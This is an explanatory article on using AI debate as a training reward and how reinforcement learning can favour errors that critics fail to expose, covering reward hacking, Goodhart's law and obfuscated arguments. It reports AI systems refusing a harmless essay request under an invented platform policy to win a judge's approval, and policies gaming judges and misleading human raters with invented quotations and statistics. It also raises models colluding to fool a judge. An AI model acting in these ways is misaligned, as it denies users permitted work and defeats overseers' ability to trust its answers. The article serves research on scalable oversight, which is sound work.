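# When AI debate is used as a training reward: policies that learn errors their critics cannot expose

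## How can a debate supply the reward for training a policy?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI models on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. One model answers a question, a second model (the critic) argues against the answer, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, decides whether the answer stands. The judge's decision is the first model's training reward. Researchers consider debate part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. A judge who would never have found a mistake alone may recognise it once the critic points it out. But the critic can also miss a mistake. If the judge misses it too, the wrong answer receives the same reward as a right one, and training makes answers like it more common.

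Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by trial and error. The model writes several answers to the same question, some procedure scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model moves a long way towards whatever the score favours, even if the score is wrong, because nothing in the process checks it.

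For some tasks, a program can easily produce a correct score by comparing the policy's final number with an answer key or running its code against a set of tests. Most work has no such check, but developers can ask another language model to do the scoring. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the basic method, which is to give an existing model the question, the text to assess, and instructions on how to judge it. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural for developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, which means that the judge would usually be weaker than the model it scores. Using human judges does not solve the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in a blog post of the same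 title that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a person can assess quickly.

A judge weaker than the policy often cannot work out the right answer, so it relies on the policy's explanation, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer look much like a right one. The judge's mistakes also follow patterns. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that language-model judges tend to favour long answers, answers in a particular position and their own output. A policy that tries enough answers will eventually find a phrasing that exploits such a pattern, and reinforcement learning will then train it to repeat that phrasing. Exploiting the judge may even be easier to learn than solving the problems, because, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, a weakness in the judge can be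 used on every question, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with some.

### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed helping the judge by giving it an adversary's view of the answer. In their game, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent gains whatever the other loses.

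Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for a trip to Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each agent has a reason to raise facts that weaken the other's case, so the judge does not have to think of passports or know how long they take to get.

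The proposal depends on a claim, which Irving and colleagues treat as empirical, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. They hope that training will settle near a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and that both agents will be honest there.

"AI Safety via Debate" draws an analogy from the theory of computation, in which a fast checking program H stands in for the human judge and q is the question. With one agent, H can confirm any claim for which some supporting answer x passes the check (∃x H(q, x)). With an opponent, x must pass whatever reply y the opponent gives (∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)). Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. With enough turns, perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can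 solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single agent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and so on until one number remains. The judge can then expose the false total by testing whether that number is prime. This assumes that Bob can tell which half is wrong. If neither side can find the flaw, the debate faces the separate problem of obfuscated arguments, which has its own literature.

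Language models in 2018 were too weak to test the idea in words, according to Quanta Magazine. The only machine experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the pictures. The players chose their moves by searching ahead, not by learning, so the experiment didn't test whether debate works for training.

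Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train agents. This is easily confused with another use of "AI debate", in which several models discuss a question when a user asks it. In the 2018 proposal, the agents improve by playing against themselves, and OpenAI, where Irving and colleagues then worked, compared the method to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go that way. Irving and colleagues wrote that after training, the agents can state their answers without debating.

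### One training step on a mathematics problem

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a large language model in this way on competition mathematics. Unlike in the 2018 game, only the policy (Alice) proposes an answer, and the critic (Bob) argues that the answer is wrong. The judge is a smaller model.

One of their problems concerns three positive numbers x, y and z for which

(x/y + y/z + z/x) + (y/x + z/y + x/z) = 8,

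and asks for the smallest possible product of the two brackets. The policy first reasons in a private scratchpad, then writes a solution that the others can see. In one debate it called the first bracket E, so that the product became E(8 − E), and derived that E could be no lower than about 3.62. It took the product at that value as its answer: (11√105 − 81)/2, or about 15.86. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97. The policy was off by less than one per cent, in a solution that looks like competent algebra.

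Next the critic reads the problem and the visible solution and writes an attack, in this case of at most 100 words. The policy had found a lower bound of 3.62 for E and assumed that E could equal it. The critic objected that E never reaches 3.62. At that value, the cubic equation whose roots should be the ratios x/y, y/z and z/x has only one real root, so no positive x, y and z produce it.

The judge then reads everything and decides whether the policy's final answer is correct. Here it checked the critic's point, found it sound and ruled against the policy without working out the correct minimum itself. This is how the 2018 proposal was meant to work, with the critic finding the flaw and the judge only having to confirm it.

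Kenton and colleagues run the judge eight times on the same debate to turn its verdicts into a number. The policy's reward, r, is its share of the votes, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the policy, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. They also apply penalties for breaking the format or the word limit. They don't use the answer key to set rewards, only to measure afterwards how often the policy was right.

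A single reward is not very informative without something to compare it with, so for each problem the training code picks one turn at random and has the model write it several times. When it picks the opening turn, the model writes several solutions, and each gets its own critique and verdict. When it picks the critic's turn, the solution stays fixed and the model writes several critiques of it. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to favour the versions that received higher rewards. The judge is frozen, meaning its weights never change.

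The critic's reward is 1 − r, so it gains from successfully attacking a correct answer as well as from exposing a wrong one. In another debate, the policy correctly solved a problem about logarithms, but the critic accused it of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the accusation. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this behaviour as part of the design. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt, and accept that it may lie as long as the pressure improves the policy's answers. Some versions of the game let the policy respond before the judge votes, which gives it some protection against false accusations.

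### Who learns, and what people end up using

In the training step above, one set of weights plays both roles under different prompts. Irving and colleagues had already given a reason to do this. If one agent is much stronger than the other, it may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, whereas a model that plays against itself at least faces an opponent with the same knowledge. The critic's skill can also grow along with the policy's. However, according to Kenton and colleagues, learning one role may interfere with learning the other.

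Developers could instead use debate to label answers. Existing models debate a collection of answers, the judge marks each one as correct or incorrect, and the marks serve as rewards for a separate policy that never takes part in a debate. Elasky and colleagues study this use of debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with a critic that may agree with an answer as well as attack it. They measure how accurate the labels are but do not train a policy with them. They also note that accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Hosseini Mohtasham and colleagues, 2026) applies a debate-based reward to generating scientific ideas, where no answer key exists.

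However developers arrange the training, the resulting policy usually answers questions without a debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the policy's first response at deployment, rather than run the whole debate for every user, because they want a policy whose answers are good in themselves. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only while both models are trying to win, and that models which were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Without a debate at deployment, if the critic missed an error during training, no critic is present to catch it when the policy repeats it to a user.

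### Reward hacking, Goodhart's law and some notation

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting mistakes in how the reward is assigned, without doing the task any better. Familiar examples are flattery, boasting and misleading the user, all of which judges tend to overrate. Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. School test scores, for example, measure learning well until schools begin to teach to the test. Early in training, the easiest way to convince the judge may be to get more problems right, so reward and accuracy rise together. Later, the policy can run out of easy ways to improve at mathematics while it still has easy ways to become more persuasive, so reward keeps rising as accuracy stalls or falls. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training against any fixed source of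 reward, however intelligent, will end like this unless something counteracts it. They propose debate as a possible countermeasure, and in their own runs it kept the judge reliable for longer.

A little notation makes the difference between the two kinds of reward easier to see. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training signal, writes a for the policy's answer, c for the critic's critique and J(a, c) for the judge's score after reading both. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is the r of the training step above. Without a critic the judge sees only the answer, and the policy learns to make J(a) as large as possible. I​n a debate with ideal players, the policy instead looks for the answer that solves

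max over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ].

The inner part finds the critique that lowers an answer's score the most. The outer part picks the answer with the highest score after that critique. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 on its own but 0.2 after the strongest critique, while another drops only from 0.8 to 0.7. Debate favours the second answer, although direct judging would favour the first. This has the same ∃x ∀y structure as the 2018 proposal, but with degrees of conviction instead of a yes or no.

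Real critics produce only the critiques they can think of, rather than searching every possible c, and the judge responds only to the ones it can follow. The expression has no term for whether a is true, so truth can affect the reward only by changing which critiques the critic produces or how the judge scores the exchange.

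## Why would training favour errors that critics cannot expose?

The same answer can score well after one critique and badly after another. Its prospects in training therefore depend on its average score over the critiques that the critic tends to write:

r(a) = average over c of J(a, c).

The training algorithm receives no other information about the answer. If a correct answer wins seven of the judge's eight votes and a wrong answer to the same question wins all eight, the algorithm pushes the policy harder towards the wrong one.

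Much of the time this pressure has the effect developers want, because wrong answers with flaws that a competent critic can point out score badly and become rare. The wrong answers that remain are mostly the ones whose flaws critics miss, much as a course of antibiotics leaves resistant bacteria behind. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive anyone, since it may be rewarded for a mistake that it shows no sign of recognising.

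Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this point for automatic checkers, such as programs that run code against tests. They compare a case in which every answer the checker accepts is correct with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the answers, rewards and weight updates follow the same distribution, and no monitor that reads only the training record can tell the cases apart. Someone can still find the errors by solving the problems independently, which adds information that the record lacks.

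### Three ways for an error to survive

In the debate about x, y and z, the critic exposed the policy's false assumption that E could equal 3.62. The error could have survived in three ways. The critic might have read the algebra and missed the error. It might have suspected that E could not reach 3.62, perhaps because the few numbers it tried never came close, but failed to explain why within its 100-word limit. Or it might have made the same objection to a judge who could not check the roots of a cubic and so believed the policy.

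An error goes unexposed when the critic does not find it, finds it but cannot explain it, or explains it without persuading the judge. The policy gets the same reward in all three cases, but a stronger critic would help most with the first and a stronger judge with the last.

As an invented example, suppose the critic finds 90% of errors, explains 90% of those it finds, and persuades the judge of 90% of those it explains. Multiplying these rates (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) shows that it exposes about 73% of errors. If the judge accepts every answer it isn't persuaded to reject, the other 27% or so of wrong answers earn full reward.

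Experiments on debate suggest how these failures arise. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the judge's labels only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was on its own. A critic that can't find the errors adds little, however well it argues. Arcadia Alignment noticed that because its critics had no private space to think, they often listed several false flaws before they reached a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them.

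### How stronger pressure changes the mix of answers

Developers often limit how far training can move a policy from the model they started with. They subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises

average reward − b × KL(new, old).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new policy gives. The number b sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the old policy. A smaller b means a weaker penalty and so more optimisation pressure.

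The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. The move pays off if the second answer has the higher value of r(a) − b × ln(new(a)/old(a)). At the optimum no such move can pay, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

new(a) = old(a) × exp(r(a)/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the old policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. Practical algorithms only approximate this optimum, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

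An invented example shows what the formula implies for debate. Suppose that before training, 60% of the policy's answers are correct, 35% are wrong in a way the critic can expose, and 5% are wrong in a way it cannot. After the debate, the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 20% of the exposable errors and 95% of the unexposable ones. The average reward at the start is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.66.

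If we now train with b = 0.1, we divide each acceptance rate by 0.1 and take the exponential, which gives e^9 ≈ 8,103 for correct answers, e^2 ≈ 7.4 for exposable errors and e^9.5 ≈ 13,360 for unexposable ones. Multiplying by the starting shares gives about 4,862, 2.6 and 668, which add up to about 5,532. Correct answers now make up 4,862/5,532, or 87.9%, unexposable errors 12.1% and exposable errors only about 0.05%.

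| Pressure | Correct | Wrong, exposable | Wrong, unexposable | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.66 |
| b = 0.2 | 88.9% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.89 |
| b = 0.1 | 87.9% | 0.05% | 12.1% | 0.91 |
| b = 0.05 | 81.5% | under 0.01% | 18.5% | 0.91 |
| b = 0.02 | 49.6% | under 0.01% | 50.4% | 0.93 |
| b = 0.01 | 7.5% | under 0.01% | 92.5% | 0.95 |

Accuracy peaks at about 89%, near b = 0.16, and then falls, but the reward never does. As b drops from 0.1 to 0.02, accuracy falls from 88% to 50% while the reward rises slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93. A developer might take that rise for the last bit of progress in a successful run.

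Once the exposable errors have gone, only the contest between the other two groups matters:

unexposable share / correct share = (0.05 / 0.60) × exp((0.95 − 0.90)/b).

Correct answers start with a twelvefold lead. At b = 0.02, the exponential is e^2.5, or about 12.2, which is just enough to cancel that lead.

In this idealised setting, very strong pressure lowers accuracy only if the judge accepts unexposed errors more often than correct answers. If it accepts both 90% of the time, the exponential stays at 1 and the ratio of unexposed errors to correct answers stays at one to twelve. Accuracy then levels off at 12/13, or about 92%, and further training does not reduce the remaining 8% of errors. If the judge accepts unexposed errors even slightly less often than correct answers, their share eventually falls towards zero.

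Dangerous errors being rare at first helps little. If they start as 0.05% of answers instead of 5%, they overtake the correct answers at roughly b = 0.007 instead of 0.02, so an error a hundred times rarer needs less than three times the pressure. The formula assumes that training can find the error, but a real run reinforces only the answers it happens to sample.

A controlled experiment without debate supports the view that the acceptance rate matters. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) rewarded models using a checker with deliberate faults, including one that made it accept wrong answers containing the trigger "python". When the checker always accepted these answers, training collapsed. When it accepted them half the time, the model stopped exploiting the fault and training went almost normally. At 80%, training was much slower, and one model seemed to be collapsing until it began to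 recover after about 100 steps. One explanation is that a trick that works only some of the time earns more reward than an average answer early on, when correct answers are scarce, but less once the policy can reliably produce them.

### Would a judge accept errors more often than correct answers?

A wrong answer can do better in a debate than a right one, partly because the critic also earns reward for defeating correct answers and will sometimes do so with a spurious critique. Each time this works, it lowers the acceptance rate of correct answers. When the truth is messy, correct answers are more exposed to such critiques than wrong ones. A correct solution to a hard problem may need many separate cases, an unfamiliar theorem or an admission that one step is only probable, and each gives the critic something to question. A wrong solution can avoid this by skipping the difficult case and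 giving a short, confident argument.

However, the judge may accept some correct answers more often than others, and training will select among correct answers too. Suppose that a sixth of the correct answers in the invented example have such careful arguments that the judge accepts 97% of them, and that it accepts 88.6% of the rest. The average for correct answers is still 90%. But at b = 0.02, accuracy is now about 85% instead of 50%, because the policy has moved towards the well-argued correct answers, which the judge accepts more often than the unexposed errors. With still more pressure, accuracy approaches 100%.

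So the averages can mislead in either direction. Under strong pressure, the result depends on whether the wrong answers that survive best do better than the correct answers that survive best. Supporters of debate can reasonably hope that a full and true argument is hard to beat. That hope seems to me more likely to hold on easy problems than on hard ones, where the policy may be unable to produce one at all.

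The example also holds the acceptance rates fixed, but they would change in real training. A critic that trains alongside the policy can learn to expose an error that used to get through, which moves the error from the third group into the second. The policy changes too. Each update to its weights affects many answers at once, so a habit that earns reward on one kind of question can spread to others. For instance, if shorter proofs attract fewer objections, the policy may start to leave out steps, and eventually leave out the step where the proof fails. This new kind of hidden error would develop through small changes that each looked harmless, and the critic would have had no practice with it.

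*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of training with imperfect checkers and concludes that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a policy can trigger can make progress stall or collapse. A checker's errors also shift as the policy improves. For debate, this suggests that a judge who sometimes votes carelessly is a smaller problem than a generally accurate judge who reliably falls for one style of argument.

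### Accuracy can fall even with equal acceptance

The formula assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately. In a neural network, the same weights produce correct answers and errors, so an update that makes one more likely can also make the other more likely. In Moya and colleagues' analysis, this is enough to break the rule that accuracy falls only when the judge prefers errors.

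They assume a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and rewards both equally. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in which the weights would have to move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. If q is the share of errors among accepted answers, then q grows whenever

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. For example, learning to write in the expected format might help a shortcut more than it helps the real method. The second term is never negative and grows with q, because accepted errors contribute more to the next update when the policy makes them more often. Accepted errors can therefore make further accepted errors more likely. In a small simulation, a policy that started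 with errors in half of its accepted answers lost accuracy throughout. One that started with 30% errors first improved and then got worse, and one that started with 10% kept improving.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so a model that copied the hint would pass. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

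The setup was designed to produce this failure. The researchers had already taught the model to copy the hint as often as to answer correctly, and copying is much easier than following the rules. There was also no critic to point out the first wrong digit. The experiment still shows that training can favour one kind of answer even when both kinds are accepted equally. The formula describes where ideal training would end up, but a real run may drift towards whichever accepted answers are easiest to learn.

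### Reward models and Goodhart's law

Researchers had seen reward diverge from quality well before anyone trained a large language model on debates. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). At the time, developers usually trained language models against a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements Gao and colleagues wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

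The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept going up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-N means sampling N responses and keeping the one that scores highest. The constant α measures the early gains and β the later losses. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. The researchers fitted the best-of-N curve on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not improve the curve.

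Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between the scores. The first is noise in the small reward model, which leads selection to favour responses whose scores are too high by chance. If the noise were well-behaved and were the only problem, the gold score would be lower than expected but would keep rising. The second reason, to which they mainly attribute the actual decline, is that some responses were unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so its judgements no longer held. In the invented example, accuracy also falls only when the policy reaches answers that the scorer prefers to the good ones.

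More data about people's preferences also lets a reward model withstand more optimization, though with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, so doubling the useful K requires squaring the number of comparisons.

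How much of this carries over to debate depends on the critic. If neither the critic nor the judge ever changes, together they are a more elaborate fixed scorer, and we should expect the gold score to peak somewhere. If the critic learns, the scorer changes along with the policy. The closest case Gao and colleagues consider is replacing the reward model k times during training, using fresh human labels each time. They calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, this would add βd log k to the final gold score and postpone the decline. But a critic gets no fresh labels, only the verdicts of the same judge. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. Their results are now four years old. Best-of-N tests with a critic present, such as Arcadia Alignment's, measure the effect of debate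 directly.

### Human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce errors that people miss, since a scorer that misjudges unusual responses might reward only nonsense that a person would reject at a glance. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method just described of training against a reward model. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories, using two different reward models, and to solve programming problems, where a program was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. They then paid 35 people to check the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to check the programs, with ten minutes for each.

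The raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters mistook a larger share of its answers for correct ones. For the stories, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

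Before training, a model that was wrong might begin by defending answer A and end up defending B. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer, using plausible quotations and statistics that it had invented. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

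These results need a large caveat. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for ICLR Blogposts, that the reward models for the story questions were never given the stories. They also found that the policy was given stories cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Such a policy can learn only to sound right. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either, but their paper does not mention the limit.

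Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the full stories and a newer language model, using one of the two reward models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely changed, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut off.

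The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one, that training can make errors harder for people to spot when the policy is unlikely to find the truth and the scorer is unlikely to recognise it. Debate is meant for questions where the judge is in roughly the same position as that scorer, and a critic who had read the story could have told the judge that a quotation was invented. Neither the original experiment nor the ICLR Blogposts rerun had such a critic, so they don't show whether one would have been enough. They do suggest that the danger is greatest on questions that are too hard for both the policy and the judge.

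### Judges that reason before they score

Language models have since become much better judges, especially when they write out their reasoning before scoring. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes them safer to train against. They followed Gao and colleagues' design and used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, some with reasoning and some without, and then trained three policies for up to 1,200 steps to answer general requests.

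Every policy that trained against a judge without reasoning ended in severe reward hacking. Its scores from that judge rose nearly to the maximum, while its scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the decline, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it either. The judges' test scores were of little use in predicting this, because trained judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold standard almost equally well on a fixed set of answers.

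The policies trained against reasoning judges appeared to do much better. Their gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. But Liu and colleagues found that the most successful policy had stopped doing what users asked. Given a request for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which chose this policy's outputs over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a public creative writing benchmark.

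This is a clear case of training producing an error that was not noticeable at the start. It also shows that a better judge can change which errors remain without eliminating them, and that checking the result with a second, stronger judge may fail if the same trick works on both. The study is weaker evidence about hidden mistakes in reasoning, because it used open-ended requests with no known correct answers and its gold standard was itself a language model.

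It also had no critic. Any critic could have pointed out in one sentence that the user asked for a harmless essay and didn't get one. It is less clear whether this would have changed the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn against this pattern, and it still gave the refusals high scores.

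## How does this differ from obfuscated arguments made by debaters?

The refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment had an obvious fault. Debate researchers have worried for longer about the opposite case, which they call an obfuscated argument. A debater's argument contains a fatal mistake, and the opponent is sure that it does, but neither debater can find it. Like an unexposed error, an obfuscated argument can earn full reward for a wrong answer, but it has a different cause and needs different remedies.

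### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that they encountered obfuscated arguments while running debates between people on physics questions. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but not answer the question themselves.

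Early on, dishonest debaters dodged questions and used words whose meaning they could change later. In response, the researchers required both sides to set out explicit claims and then continue the debate on just one of them. They also let a debater question a member of the other team who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, which made it harder to shift meanings.

The new rules did not stop a dishonest debater from building a large argument out of plausible claims, a few of them false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied, and the opponent had no easy way to find the flaw without checking every claim. The honest arguments were also long, and some had about 30 claims before the researchers had written out half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the simplest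 claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

The researchers published examples of the tactic but didn't report how often it fooled judges, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments therefore show that people can build such arguments, but not how often a trained model would.

### How a debater can hide a flaw even from itself

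To defend a wrong answer with an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. At least one of these assertions is false, but the debater doesn't need to know which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way.

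Barnes and Christiano work this out in formal logic. Let F be a false statement and A a statement with an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater asserts

A, and A ⇒ F,

where ⇒ means "if … then". If A is false, the assertion of A is the mistake. If A is true, the mistake is A ⇒ F. An opponent who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which one to attack.

To defend A, the debater picks another statement B that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, the debater does the same with a statement C. Exactly one of these four assertions is false, and each has a one in four chance of being false. For instance, if A and B are both false, then B ⇒ A is true, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic, so the false assertion is (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. Each round leaves only one assertion false but doubles the total, which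 exceeds a million after 20 rounds.

A simple example of an obfuscated argument uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test can confirm that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice says it is prime. She picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X (leaving out the number itself). Bob has run the test, so he knows at least one of these claims is false. But if he could reliably say which, he could find the factors, which is far harder than running the test. In the prime-counting game from the 2018 proposal, Bob won by always picking the half with the mistake in it, which he can't do here.

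### Why failing to find the flaw proves nothing

Suppose an argument has a million steps, and the judge can check 1,000 of them at random. If exactly one step is wrong, the judge has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one such flaw, 1,000 clean checks should lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw from 50% to 49.97%.

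The judge learns just as little from Bob's failure to find the flaw. Bob can only say that a mistake exists somewhere, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a true argument. False arguments can win by being large if the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob can't locate a flaw, but long true arguments lose if the judge sides with Bob instead.

Bob's failure to find a flaw is good evidence for an argument only if he would probably have found a flaw had there been one. Barnes and Christiano use this point to challenge their own example. Both debaters understand the ideas used to prove that the primality test works, so they would notice a mistake in the proof, but neither can search for factors effectively. If the honest debater can explain this difference to the judge, the judge can trust the proof and ignore the claims about factors. Barnes and Christiano saw no such difference in the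 physics debates. An experienced physicist may feel that an opponent's approach makes a problem messier than it should be, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to turn into an argument a layperson can check.

"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" concludes that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. This is much weaker than the 2018 result about PSPACE, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. For realistic debaters, the paper puts the limit at a much smaller class called MA, which is roughly the problems where a debater can write out the whole argument for a judge to check.

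*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a protocol that works within this limit. Alice writes out every step in terms a person could judge, Bob points to a bad one, and the judge checks only that step. But the full argument may be far too long to write out, even when an AI model can reach the answer quickly using shortcuts it learned in training.

The same post discusses letting Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. If she wrongly denies it, he reveals the prime. If she admits she can't tell, she undermines her claims about RSA-2048. This works only when Bob can make up problems that he already knows how to solve and that look just like the real ones. The post gives a counterexample based on cryptographic puzzles, where making a solved puzzle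 is as hard as solving one.

### Both failures on one question

Suppose a researcher asks an AI model to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the model wrongly answers that it does.

In one version of the debate, the policy makes an obfuscated argument. It supports its answer with thousands of small claims about which trials were well run and how to combine them. The critic has good independent reasons to think the conclusion is false, but each claim looks plausible, and neither the critic nor the policy can tell which of them is mistaken.

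In another version, the policy writes a two-page review in which it mistakes one trial's standard error for the standard deviation. The standard deviation is much larger, so the review greatly exaggerates the effect of caffeine in that trial. Anyone who compared the review with the trial's own table would see the error. But the critic uses its 100 words to criticize the choice of trials, and the judge accepts the answer. Training can make unexposed errors like this more common.

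| | Obfuscated argument | Unexposed error |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the flaw | A debater defending a claim | The policy, when it answers |
| Where the flaw sits | In the argument for the answer | In the answer itself |
| What is hard | Finding the flaw, even when both sides know it exists | Finding it, explaining it or persuading the judge |
| When it arises | Within a single debate | In a single debate at first, then more often as training rewards it |
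| What remains without a debate at deployment | Any wrong answer that the argument helped to reward | The wrong answer, with no critic to question it |

A better critic would probably have caught the mistake about the standard error. It might not help with the thousands of small claims, because a policy that improves along with its critic can also build larger arguments.

### When the answer is itself an argument

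The two problems coincide when the user wants the argument and not just its conclusion. Suppose the task is to prove a theorem, and the policy writes an 80-page proof with an unjustified step in one lemma. Because the proof is the answer, that step is a flaw in both the argument and the answer.

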